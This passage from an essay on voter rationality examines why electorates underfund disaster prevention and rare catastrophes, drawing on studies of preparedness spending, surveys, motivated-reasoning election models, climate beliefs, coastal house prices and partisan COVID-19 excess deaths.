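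Healy and Malhotra estimated how much preparedness spending reduced later disaster damage in counties. Spending 1 per cent more over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar, in a single four-year cycle. Projects such as levees keep working after that, so Healy and Malhotra also counted later savings. They assumed that the projects wear out by 6 per cent a year and discounted future savings by 4 per cent a year. After both adjustments, the savings from each dollar are worth about $5.00 in the first cycle, $3.39 in the second, $2.30 in the third and so on, or about $15 in total.

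The margin of error on the $15 estimate implies a total anywhere from about $3 to $27, though even $3 would be a good return. The estimate is also an average for projects that governments chose to build. The next project would probably save less, because governments tend to build the most urgent ones first.

Healy and Malhotra call voters myopic, but their tests don't show that voters simply care about the present. Spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years, and preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term won no more votes than longer ones. The effect depended instead on who got the money, since relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals but not when it went to shared needs such as clearing debris. Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness that also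 benefited individuals directly, because almost no preparedness spending did.

A farmer can vote for the party that compensated him without holding any false belief about floods. His behaviour looks more like ordinary self-interest than the public-spirited error that Caplan describes. Or he may know about the cheque but not about the levee. The estimated effect of relief on votes may also be somewhat too high. Counties that had supported the president's party received more relief. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but they could not adjust for the possibility that the government sent money to places where it already expected to gain votes.

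### What Americans say they want

Healy and Malhotra inferred what voters wanted from how they voted. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024; printed in the Journal of Politics in April 2026), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short asked people directly, surveying 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent thought the government should put prevention ahead of relief, and 20 per cent thought the reverse. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people who distrust government also preferred prevention.

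Many people agree with almost any sensible-sounding survey proposal, so Gilens and colleagues tested how firm these opinions were. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30 per cent mentioned prevention and 33 per cent mentioned relief. They also gave everyone nine reasons to favour prevention and ten to favour relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for prevention and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. Support for putting relief first averaged 0.61 among people who had read only the reasons for relief and 0.55 among those who had read both.

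In another test, which more closely resembled an election, participants rated imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to spend more on disasters, and others who had declined to. Extra spending on prevention improved a governor's rating 3.3 times as much as extra spending on relief. Prevention spending also raised the share of people who said they would definitely vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

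Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven proposals solely about disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved nine of them (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of all proposals from state legislatures over a similar period. Voters have agreed to pay for flood control in Texas and dams in New Jersey, for example. This is useful evidence that people will pay for prevention, but one more defeat would have put the approval rate below the average. Legislatures may also put such proposals to voters just after a disaster, when support is high. In 2006, Californians voted by 64 to 36 per cent to borrow $4.1 billion for flood defences. A poll about two weeks earlier had found 60 per cent support among people with an opinion, which Gilens and colleagues take as a sign that people mean what they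 say in surveys about prevention. But Healy and Malhotra think the shock of Hurricane Katrina the year before helped to win the vote.

The survey questions may also make prevention look easier to support than it is. Gilens and colleagues described it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which assumes that the disaster would otherwise happen and that the spending would work. Real voters have to judge both.

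Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked a harder question, having 2,618 Americans divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The typical respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. This is less than half, as Bechtel and Mannino emphasise, but it is also a far larger share than the government spends on it, as Gilens and colleagues emphasise. Bechtel and Mannino estimate that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010.

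Bechtel and Mannino also found some sign of mistaken beliefs. Participants who were told that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion gave preparedness about $5 million more than the rest did. In another question, a local government proposed a dam on a river that flooded once every ten years. The dam would prevent $20 million of damage each time. Even when it cost only $2 million, more than 30 per cent of people opposed it or were indifferent. People who described themselves as patient were more supportive, but people who had lived through disasters were not, which suggests that inexperience alone does not explain why voters ignore disasters.

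An experiment in *Prevention or relief* (2026) also found no general preference for relief. Participants read about an imaginary town facing a flood and rated either prevention or relief. When the townspeople had refused to cooperate with the government, people supported prevention more than relief. This refusal made participants less willing to pay for the town's relief but did not affect their support for prevention.

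### How voters can want prevention and not reward it

People in these surveys knew what the governor had spent because the researchers told them, but real voters mostly don't know. A television crew will film a president handing out aid in a flooded town, but is much less likely to film a levee holding. Voters also cannot see the flood that would have happened without the levee.

Suppose that learning about a governor's spending has the effects that Gilens and colleagues measured, so that prevention persuades 9.9 per cent of the people who hear of it and relief persuades 1.5 per cent. If one voter in a hundred hears about the prevention spending and two in three hear about the relief, prevention wins about a tenth of a percentage point of the vote and relief wins a full point. Relief would win ten times as many votes even though voters would care far more about prevention. An effect of a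 tenth of a point would be too small for Healy and Malhotra to distinguish from zero.

Healy and Malhotra's finding that larger projects won no more votes than smaller ones is some evidence against this explanation, since people should be more likely to notice a larger project. But a large levee may get little more news coverage than a small one. They had no measure of coverage, so they could not test whether it made the difference.

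Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes about preparedness than about relief. According to Gilens and colleagues, the legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. Members of the public who learned what their state spent wanted it to spend about six times as much on each, so they were not making a strict choice between the two.

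A legislator who thinks that preparedness wins few votes is right about past elections, but she would be wrong to conclude that voters don't want it. This mistake can sustain itself, because if she expects no credit for a levee, she won't publicise it, and voters who haven't heard of it won't give her credit. She will also get letters from flood victims who need money, but not from people whose homes stayed dry.

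This makes disaster spending a weak case for rational irrationality, because most Americans seem to have roughly the right belief about prevention, although many undervalue it. Voters' inattention seems to be the larger problem, and Downs's theory explains it well, since a voter gains almost nothing by finding out who paid for a levee. Motivated reasoning could still contribute if people avoid thinking about disasters out of fear, but then we would expect few to mention prevention unprompted, and nearly as many did so as mentioned relief. It could also affect beliefs about a particular danger, since someone can think prevention is wise in general and still find it comforting to believe that her own river will never flood. Such comforting beliefs may be easier to hold about a catastrophe that has never happened than about a hurricane.

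If lack of attention is the problem, politicians should be able to win votes by publicising what they do, as Wittman's theory suggests. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party*, Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. He expects little backlash if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain what it is for. These conditions are demanding, and it is unclear why so few politicians have taken the opportunity if it is as large as the survey suggests.

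One government programme came close to testing whether voters reward preparedness spending they know about. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness, and worked with local businesses and leaders to make residents aware of the programme. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the Democrats, who then held the White House, did 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme had helped to limit the damage.

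## Why the problem may be worse for rare catastrophes

Floods and hurricanes happen often enough for most Americans to see the point of preparing for them, even if few notice who does the preparing. Voters have much less evidence to judge by when a catastrophe has never happened, or happens once in several lifetimes.

Porter and Gibbons discuss the most extreme cases in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, which argues that justice may not require democracy. They define an existential catastrophe as one that would permanently destroy people's ability to develop a sense of justice and an idea of a good life. Human extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. They observe that most such risks involve long timescales, low probabilities and complex subjects. Each of these weakens a check that normally limits voters' mistakes.

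### Experience, blame and common sense

Voters have little or no experience of rare catastrophes. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, pandemics as damaging as COVID-19 have come about once a century, so most people live through one at most. Nobody has lived through a pandemic that killed most of humanity, and if one ended civilisation, no later electorate could learn from it. Voters can learn something from near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, but a voter who wants to feel safe can take a near miss as proof that the safeguards work.

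Governments have less reason to fear blame at the next election when a risk is spread over a long period. Shulman and Thornley combine published estimates of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, and put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at 17 per cent or more over a century. If the risk is constant, 17 per cent a century is about 0.7 per cent in a four-year term. These figures rest on judgement, because there are no past cases to count. But even if they are right, a government that ignores the danger for a term has a better than 99 per cent chance of facing the voters before such a catastrophe happens.

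Common sense is less useful for judging complex risks. Porter and Gibbons give the example of AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, a risk they think nobody can understand properly without some computer science and decision theory. Common sense also limits errors by making them embarrassing. In a town that floods every few years, someone who says the river is harmless sounds foolish to her neighbours. If she says engineered viruses are harmless, or that one will soon kill everybody, her neighbours may know too little to object.

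Downs's ignorant voter would judge rare catastrophes badly even without getting any pleasure from false beliefs. For rational irrationality to add to this explanation, a voter's own mistaken beliefs must do that voter little harm, even when everyone's life is at stake.

### The price of error when lives are at stake

To put a price on a wrong vote about a catastrophe, we need to know what safety is worth to the voter. Economists estimate this from what people pay for small reductions in risk, for example by buying bicycle helmets, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. This sum is called the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million, a standard figure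 in American government. On that basis, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's output per person.

A policy that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 is therefore worth about $10,000 to each voter. A voter with a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive should expect to lose a sixtieth of a cent by voting against it, the same as for any other policy worth $10,000 to her. Her expected loss stays small even for greater risks, because she has only one life to lose. Even if we valued her life at $100 million, a vote that would kill her if decisive would cost her less than two dollars in expectation.

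Shulman and Thornley describe a package that includes safer laboratories, prototype vaccines, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade, or about $1,200 per American, and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even valuing lives at only $7 million and discounting future benefits heavily, they find it worth about $517 billion to Americans now alive, or nearly $1,600 each. The 0.1-point estimate is their judgement, not a measurement. If it is right, a selfish voter should want the package, but she would lose almost nothing by believing it useless.

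A wrong vote costs far more to a voter who cares about other people. If the policy is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million people, it is worth $3 trillion to the country, so a wrong vote does $50,000 of harm in expectation. That vote costs her $50,000 if she cares about strangers as much as herself, $500 if she gives their welfare a hundredth of the weight she gives her own, and still $5 if she gives it a ten-thousandth.

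So Caplan's claim that error is nearly free needs stronger assumptions for rare catastrophes than for tariffs. For the price of error to fall to $1, a voter would have to be unwilling to give up more than two cents to bring strangers $1,000. Some people may be that selfish, but most people who give to charity are not. For a less selfish voter, the price would be that low only if she never suspected that she was wrong, or if her concern for other people did not grow in proportion to their number.

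### Do people respond to scale?

In a survey published in 1992, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. The plan would save 2,000 birds in one version of the survey, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in a third. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The payments were hypothetical, and each person saw only one number, with no other to compare it to. Still, if people valued each bird, the offers should have risen much more.

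Porter and Gibbons think people respond too little to risks that involve large numbers or probabilities that are hard to calculate. Healy and Malhotra's county data fit this, since larger preparedness projects won no more votes than smaller ones, though voters may not have heard about either. In the survey on chemicals that Caplan cites, many people feared any exposure to pesticides, however small. This is also insensitivity to scale, but it makes people worry too much about tiny doses rather than too little about huge dangers.

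If a voter would pay at most $10,000 to protect the country, whether from a recession or from extinction, the expected cost to her of a wrong vote is a sixtieth of a cent in both cases. But the truth about extinction may be more unpleasant. Suppose, as in the earlier flood example, that each dollar of expected loss causes her five cents' worth of worry. A 1 per cent risk of death, which is an expected loss of $100,000, would then cause her $5,000 worth of worry.

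But someone who does not respond to scale may not feel that much worry either. If she finds extinction no more frightening than a bad flood, she has little to gain from denying the risk. Insensitivity to scale therefore better explains why voters do not bother to correct their errors than why they want to make them.

### An election among frightened voters

Denter (2025), in *Motivated Reasoning and the Political Economy of Climate Change Inaction*, models an election in which voters dread bad news. The model could describe other dangers besides climate change. In the model, climate change is either mild or severe, and two candidates know which. They care only about winning, and each promises either a cheap policy, which suits mild change, or a costly one, which suits severe change.

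In Denter's model, voters lose nothing if climate change is mild and the government chooses the cheap policy. If the government chooses the costly policy instead, they lose 1, and the other losses are measured in the same unit. If climate change is severe, they lose Δ (delta) under the costly policy and Δ + β (beta) under the cheap one.

| Voters' loss | Cheap policy | Costly policy |
|---|---|---|
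| Climate change is mild | 0 | 1 |
| Climate change is severe | Δ + β | Δ |

Each voter receives a signal, such as a news report or a hot summer, that points towards mild or severe climate change. She can treat it as stronger or weaker evidence than it is, and she picks the interpretation that makes the future look best. The basic model has so many voters that no single vote is ever decisive, so deceiving herself does her no harm, which takes literally Caplan's idea that irrational political beliefs have zero price for the voter.

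What she wants to believe depends on κ (kappa), the probability she gives to the costly policy being enacted. If climate change is mild, she expects to lose κ, because the costly policy would be a waste. If it is severe, she expects to lose Δ plus β times the chance that the government fails to act, or Δ + (1 − κ) × β. Severe change is the more bearable belief only if κ is greater than Δ + (1 − κ) × β. Rearranging this gives Denter's condition:

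κ > (β + Δ) / (β + 1)

Suppose β is 2. The condition then requires κ to be above 0.83 if Δ is 0.5, and above 1.17 if Δ is 1.5. Because κ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so in the second case nobody wants to believe that climate change is severe. The table shows the losses a voter expects at different levels of trust.

| Chance she gives to the costly policy (κ) | If change is mild | If severe, with Δ = 0.5 | If severe, with Δ = 1.5 |
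|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

With Δ at 0.5, a voter who is nearly sure that the government will act would rather believe that the money is necessary, so she accepts an alarming signal and dismisses a reassuring one. Every other voter in the table would rather believe that change is mild, and so accepts the reassuring signal and dismisses the alarming one. People who refuse a free test for Huntington's disease, which doctors cannot cure, resemble the voters with a Δ of 1.5.

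A voter then chooses between the candidates. The costly policy saves her β if climate change is severe and wastes 1 if it is mild, so she prefers it if she puts the chance of severe change above 1/(1 + β), which is one in three when β is 2. Denter assumes that voters start with a belief below that threshold. If Δ is above 1, those who receive alarming signals ignore them and keep their original belief, while those who receive reassuring signals become certain that change is mild. Everyone votes for the cheap policy, so a candidate who offered the costly one would lose. Both candidates therefore offer the cheap policy, even when they know that climate change is severe.

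If Δ is below 1, the election has two possible outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what voters expect. If voters trust politicians to choose the right policy, they accept alarming signals and vote on them, so politicians win by choosing the right policy. But voters who expect the cheap policy whatever happens ignore the signals, and politicians then choose the cheap policy.

Denter also assumes that the signals are good enough for an unbiased majority to choose correctly, so any failure comes from motivated belief. On a very complex risk, the signals may not be that good, and then even unbiased voters would choose the cheap policy.

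### What the model implies when far more is at stake

The model does not imply that voters will always neglect the worst catastrophes. Suppose that failing to act against a severe danger costs 99 times as much as acting against a harmless one, so that β is 99, and that Δ is 1.5. Voters still ignore every alarm, but they should now support protection if they think there is more than a 1 per cent chance that the danger is severe. Voters who initially put that chance at 2 per cent will vote for protection even after dismissing the alarms. Protection therefore wins when the danger is real, because most voters then receive alarming signals. If voters initially put the chance at half a per cent, protection loses even when the danger is real.

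With stakes this large, denial leads to neglect only among voters who already thought the catastrophe nearly impossible. Many people may think this about an event that has never happened, and the warnings they chose to ignore might have changed their minds.

In Denter's extension to voters who incur a penalty for deceiving themselves, a worse catastrophe requires a larger penalty to prevent self-deception. Suppose that β is 2, Δ is 1.5, and a voter starts with a 25 per cent belief in severe change and expects no help from the government. If she accepts overwhelming evidence that change is severe, she expects a loss of 3.5. If she ignores it, she keeps her 25 per cent belief and expects a loss of about 0.9. She will therefore ignore the evidence if the penalty is less than the difference, about 2.6. If Δ were 0.5, a penalty of about 1.9 would be enough to stop her.

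Which warnings people ignore depends on whether larger self-deceptions are harder to sustain. If all self-deceptions are equally hard, voters deceive themselves only to escape the most frightening news, and they accept weak warnings that would not upset them much. If larger distortions are harder, voters accept overwhelming evidence almost at face value and discount warnings of middling strength the most. The second case seems more realistic, since a flooded city is harder to explain away than a disputed forecast. The evidence before an unprecedented catastrophe is likely to be of middling strength.

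In both versions, politicians ignore severe climate change if self-deception is easy enough, and respond to it otherwise. Candidates who care about the country as well as winning may still offer the costly policy, but only if each expects the other to do so. A candidate whose rival offers the cheap policy would lose the election by telling the truth, and the country would get the cheap policy anyway.

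### Catastrophic rhetoric and trust in government

If voters learn about Δ from what campaigners and politicians tell them, frightening language could backfire. Denter argues that describing severe climate change as catastrophic may push Δ above 1 in voters' minds, so that they stop listening to warnings altogether. As evidence, he notes that Google searches in the United States for "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" became relatively more common from about 2019. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they cared a great deal about climate change rose from 36 per cent in 2016 to 44 per cent in 2018, then fell to 37 per cent in 2023.

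This is weak evidence, because a pandemic and a surge in inflation also came between the last two surveys, and either could have drawn attention away from the climate. The argument also applies only to some frightening messages. Δ is the loss that remains after the government has done everything right. A campaigner who says that ruin is coming whatever we do raises Δ, but one who says that we can avoid ruin by acting now raises β. If β rises from 2 to 9 while Δ stays at 0.5, voters need to be 95 per cent sure of action, not 83 per cent, before they will believe a warning, but they will vote for the costly policy at a 10 per cent chance of severe change instead of 33 per cent. Denter quotes a psychology textbook that advises anyone who frightens people to also show them how to avoid the danger.

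To test the role of trust, Denter compared 19 countries. Where the share of the public with confidence in the national government was 10 percentage points higher, the country scored about 5 points higher on a 100-point index of climate performance. Trust alone accounted for 22 per cent of the variation in scores, and the relationship held after he controlled for oil reserves and exposure to climate disasters. However, the sample is very small, and people may trust governments because they perform well. Scandinavian countries score highly on both measures and differ from Colombia and Poland in many other ways. The comparison also uses general confidence in government rather than κ, the belief that the government will adopt a costly climate policy.

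### Policies that are themselves bad news

A government's response to a danger can be alarming too. If it suddenly stockpiles protective suits, people will wonder what it knows. Levy (2014), in *Soothing politics*, models an election in which voters can ignore bad news to stay optimistic, but also infer the state of the world from what politicians do. The link to Caplan's argument is clear in the working paper, *Soothing Politics* (2010), which assumes that a voter in a large election loses almost nothing by manipulating their own information. Politicians may therefore avoid a useful policy because adopting it would reveal bad news that voters want to ignore.

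In Levy's model, voters forget bad news, while in Denter's they remember it but misjudge how much it proves. The two models still reach similar results. Voters who expect good policy have less reason to avoid the facts, and politicians have more reason to choose good policy when voters face the facts. A country can therefore end up with voters who face the facts and good policy, or with voters who avoid the facts and worse policy. Levy's model also gives a reason why politicians might not publicise preparations for a catastrophe, even if voters would approve of them in a survey.

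These models depend on politicians following voters' wishes. But *Confirmation bias and signaling in Downsian elections* (Millner, Ollivier and Simon, 2017) finds that when voters are unbiased and try to infer what candidates know, candidates choose platforms more extreme than their own information justifies. A politician with mild concerns about a new disease might then promise a drastic response to seem well informed.

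### When the alarming belief is the attractive one

A voter who wrongly expects a catastrophe also loses almost nothing from her mistake. A useless $400 billion programme would cost her about $1,200, but her vote is so unlikely to decide whether it passes that voting for it costs her only a five-hundredth of a cent in expectation. The expected cost of being wrong therefore gives voters no more reason to be calm than to be alarmed.

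Under Denter's equations, voters can also be too alarmed. Suppose β is 2, Δ is 0.5, and voters initially put the probability of severe climate change at 40 per cent, above the one-in-three level at which they support the costly policy. If they all expect that policy to win, they would rather believe that the money is necessary. They then believe every warning and dismiss every reassurance, and both candidates offer the costly policy even when they know that climate change is mild. Denter excludes this outcome by assuming that voters need persuading before they support climate action. That assumption may be fair for climate change, but it need not hold for every danger.

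Alarm can also bring rewards unrelated to relief, such as feeling wise, having someone to blame or finding friends who share the fear. The evidence that people enjoy believing in doom is indirect. Caplan's evidence that the public is too gloomy about the economy shows that widespread pessimism is possible, but not that people enjoy it.

Dread can make people too cautious even when they get no enjoyment from it. Frightened people may demand any protection on offer, even if it does not work. Many people think that reducing the risks from chemicals can never be too expensive, but a government that believed this about every unlikely catastrophe would soon run out of money. Jones finds that spending nothing to prevent extinction is sometimes best, mainly when the risk is low and the available measures do little to reduce it.

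COVID-19 shows how hard it is to recognise excessive caution. Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 per cent of national output, or roughly $3,400 each, in the face of a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of them. That is far less than the $30,000 that avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death is worth at the standard value of a life, but the comparison leaves out how many deaths the caution prevented, and Jones sees little sign that 4 per cent was the best amount. Much of the caution was also private. Someone who stays at home protects herself for certain, so she has far more reason to take the danger seriously than when she votes.

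### Which error wins

Whether voters neglect a risk depends partly on why they hold biased beliefs about it. If they mainly want to feel safe, nearly everyone will lean towards neglect, and their errors will not cancel out. If they want to belong to a group, they may lean towards neglect or alarm, depending on what the group thinks. Thaler found that party loyalty biased people's judgements of political news, while the wish to think well of the world had a negligible effect on non-political questions. This is evidence against relying too heavily on Denter's and Levy's accounts of frightened voters, although Thaler's questions did not involve threats to anyone's life.

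Group loyalty can bias a voter's beliefs only if the group has a position, and parties rarely take positions on dangers that few people have heard of. Motivated reasoning also seems weak on unfamiliar topics. The most likely error about an obscure risk is therefore neglect, mostly from ignorance and inattention. Once the parties disagree about the risk, the same warning may move voters' beliefs further apart. *Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) models supporters and opponents of a proposal who see the same public signal and distort it in opposite directions. If voters distorted a warning this way, some would be too calm and others too frightened, and policy would follow the median voter's error.

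Voters usually have reason to neglect protection against rare catastrophes, because they pay the taxes for it now and may never see the benefit. Visible events can reverse this for a while. Porter and Gibbons note that people respond more to dangers they can see than to dangers they know only from data, so a near miss on television may frighten voters more than a larger risk in a scientific report. Voters are probably also less likely to neglect a danger when they can blame someone for it. Nobody causes a supervolcano, so a voter who worries about one has no enemy to condemn and few allies to join, unlike a voter who worries about a danger from a company or a foreign government.

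## What voters believe about climate change, pandemics, nuclear power and AI

To call an opinion about a danger biased, we need something to compare it with. Caplan compared voters with economists. For climate change, pandemics, nuclear power and AI, the comparison has to be with scientists and engineers, who agree far more about some of these dangers than others. Almost all of them agree that COVID-19 vaccines saved lives, but they are deeply divided over whether AI could destroy humanity.

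The four dangers also differ in how much a mistaken belief can harm the person who holds it. Someone who wrongly dismisses climate change loses almost nothing by voting on that belief, though he may lose money if he buys a house on a low-lying beach. In a pandemic, a person may die of the disease if he wrongly dismisses a vaccine and goes without it.

### Climate change

Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that human activity is warming the planet. They agree less about how much damage the warming will do. Polls often ask how worried people are, but science cannot settle how worried a person should be. *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (Jones 2026) reports that 44 per cent of American adults told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about climate change, close to the record of 46 per cent in 2020. In a 2017 Gallup poll, 57 per cent said global warming would not pose a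 serious threat to their own way of life. An elderly man in Minnesota could accept everything climate scientists believe and still give that answer, so these figures don't measure how many people hold false beliefs.

Gallup's polls bear on Denter's suggestion that catastrophic language makes people stop listening to warnings. Worry about climate change peaked after "climate emergency" was in common use, and six years later it had almost returned to that peak. If frightening language did make people stop listening, the effect does not seem to have lasted.

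Public opinion differs most clearly from the scientific consensus on whether people are causing global warming. Americans divide by party on this question, and overall opinion seems fairly steady, judging by a 2026 headline from the National Center for Science Education, *Acceptance of human-driven climate change remains steady in the U.S. population*.

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2012), in *The Polarizing Impact of Science Literacy and Numeracy*, tested whether the people who reject the scientific view of climate change are those who know least about science. About 1,500 American adults rated the risk from it from 0 to 10. The people who knew most about science and reasoned best with numbers were slightly less concerned than the rest. They were also the most divided, with knowledge going with more concern among people who valued equality and community and less among people who valued authority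 and private enterprise.

Kahan calls this a "tragedy of the risk-perception commons". In the tragedy of the commons, each herder gains by putting another cow on a shared pasture, and together the herders ruin it. Similarly, each person gains by agreeing with friends and neighbours about climate change, and one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate. But everyone suffers if the country cannot agree on what the evidence shows.

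Kahan's theory is close to Caplan's, except that for Kahan believing the truth can be harmful as well as unpleasant. In an essay in Nature, he described a barber in a small South Carolina town who would soon be out of work if he asked his customers to sign a petition for action on climate change. Someone in that position has reason to avoid the correct view even if he would find it pleasant to believe.

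The survey is weaker evidence for this explanation than it may seem. A rating from 0 to 10 has no right answer, so we can't tell from a widening gap which side is moving away from the evidence, or whether both are. People who know more science may also read more, and if each side reads different newspapers, the best-read will disagree most even if they don't want to please their neighbours. In a 2019 review in Nature Climate Change, the political scientists James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued more generally that most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about the climate would look the same if people were trying to be accurate but disagreed about which sources were credible. A conservative who distrusts the United Nations will discount its climate reports, just as Dora and Emil each discounted studies that surprised them. Loyalty may partly explain why people trust the sources they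 do, but we can't use a survey taken at one moment to separate loyalty from a desire to be accurate.

### House buyers and rising seas

House purchases are a better test of whether people believe what they say about climate change, because buyers who are wrong about sea-level rise can lose a lot of money. About 2 per cent of American homes, worth $882 billion, are at risk of being under water by 2100.

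Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, matched sales records for more than ten million homes with government projections of sea-level rise and survey estimates of the share of people in each place who believed in climate change. Where that share was one standard deviation above the national average, homes projected to be under water sold for about 7 per cent less.

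Property buyers went on disagreeing about climate change even with thousands of dollars at risk, so their beliefs are more than talk, at least when they buy property. This counts against expressive responding as a full explanation of what sceptics tell pollsters, and against a simple reading of Caplan in which people drop their political beliefs as soon as money is involved.

However, Baldauf and colleagues point out that the gap could come from believers overreacting, sceptics underreacting, or both. Being wrong may also cost a buyer less than the price difference suggests. The owner of a house that will flood in 2090 will probably have sold it by 2050, and he loses only if buyers have become more worried by then. If his neighbourhood still attracts people who share his doubts, he can sell to one of them. In Baldauf and colleagues' model, people like to live among owners who think as they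 do, so believers and sceptics can end up in separate neighbourhoods where homes with similar risks sell at different prices.

Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. Baldauf and colleagues describe a study by Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis that put the average discount for exposed homes at 7 per cent, rising to 8.5 per cent where people worry most. In that study, beliefs affected prices only for owner-occupied homes. Investors, who have less reason to care what the neighbours think, demanded a larger discount. Murfin and Spiegel found that rising seas had very little effect on prices, but their method relied on places where the land is sinking. Baldauf and colleagues note that many of these places are in Texas and Louisiana, where sceptics are common, so their own account predicts a small discount there.

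In *Partisan Residential Sorting on Climate Change Risk*, Bernstein, Billings and colleagues (2022) found that Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to own homes exposed to sea-level rise, even after allowing for the owners' other characteristics and the value of the home. The gap was more than 5 percentage points and had more than doubled in six years. It did not appear among renters, who can move before the sea rises, or for current flood risk. According to Smeal Magazine's *The Politics of Coastal Homes*, Republicans and Democrats seemed equally willing to buy houses exposed to storm surges, and the researchers said they did not know which side was making the right long-term decision.

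That pattern is roughly what we would expect from Caplan's account of rationality on standby. A storm surge could ruin a buyer next autumn, so he ignores party and looks at the map. He is less careful about a rise in sea level over seventy years, and believes what he likes to believe. But a buyer who only wanted the truth could behave in the same way. Past floods, insurance premiums and neighbours' stories give both parties the same information about storms, while buyers have to take projections for 2090 on trust, and the two parties trust different people.

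*Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024) offers the best evidence that missing information matters. In late 2020 the property website Redfin randomly chose some of its 17.5 million users to see a flood score from 1 to 10 for every home they looked at, and its chance of flooding over 30 years. Among people who had been searching for high-risk homes, those who saw the scores were looking at homes with 12 per cent less flood risk after two months. They made offers on homes with scores about 57 per cent lower than those chosen by similar users who had not seen the information.

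Users in Republican and Democratic counties responded alike to the flood scores. If Republicans had been protecting a cherished belief, they should have paid less attention to them. The result suggests that many buyers of risky homes had not known the risk, as Downs would have guessed. But a climate sceptic can avoid a house with a score of 9 without accepting a politician's view of the climate or voting differently. The experiment therefore shows that people use accurate information when it concerns their own house, but it reveals much less about whether they would accept it on the question that divides the parties.

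Private stakes can also fail to correct errors because the people who worry least about a risk may be the most willing to take it on. Bakkensen and Barrage (2022), in *Going Underwater?*, surveyed people door to door in Rhode Island and found that they significantly underestimated the risk of flooding. Residents on the coast worried less than their inland neighbours, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Shore Dwellers Perceive Less Risk from Flooding*. Some coastal owners may play down the danger because they would rather not think about it, like Akerlof and Dickens's workers in a dangerous trade. But even if none did, buyers who worried least about flooding would tend to outbid the others, so the people with the most at stake would be the most inclined to underestimate the risk. Bakkensen and Barrage estimate that coastal homes in the area they studied sold for 6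 to 13 per cent more than they were worth.

Living near the water seems to shift political opinions a little in the other direction. In *Rising seas, rising concerns*, Reny, Reeves and Christenson used several hundred thousand survey responses and voting returns from nearly 30,000 precincts, and found an association between lasting exposure to rising seas and people's opinions and behaviour on global warming. Earlier researchers had mostly doubted that experiencing climate change has such lasting effects. People choose where to live, though, so exposure may not be the cause.

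American climate policy has changed with the party in power rather than following a settled public view. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again in Trump's second term. This pattern is easier to explain by party loyalty than by a shared wish for comforting beliefs, which would have led both parties to neglect climate change.

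### COVID-19 vaccines

Caplan begins his chapter on rational irrationality with a passage from Descartes, who expected to find more truth in the reasoning of people who would suffer badly for a mistake than in that of a scholar in his study. The COVID-19 vaccines are a hard test of that idea. Expert judgement was clear, because trials and later records showed that the vaccines greatly reduced the risk of dying, and people who wrongly rejected them bore much of the harm themselves.

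Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, linked death records in Florida and Ohio to 2017 voter files. Using deaths in 2018 and 2019, they estimated how many members of each party would have died each week without a pandemic, allowing for age, county and season. The table gives excess deaths, meaning those above that estimate, as a percentage of expected deaths. The last column is the gap between the parties after adjusting for age and state, so it differs slightly from a simple subtraction.

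| Period | Republicans | Democrats | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before vaccines were open to all adults (March 2020 to March 2021) | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| Afterwards (April to December 2021) | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |
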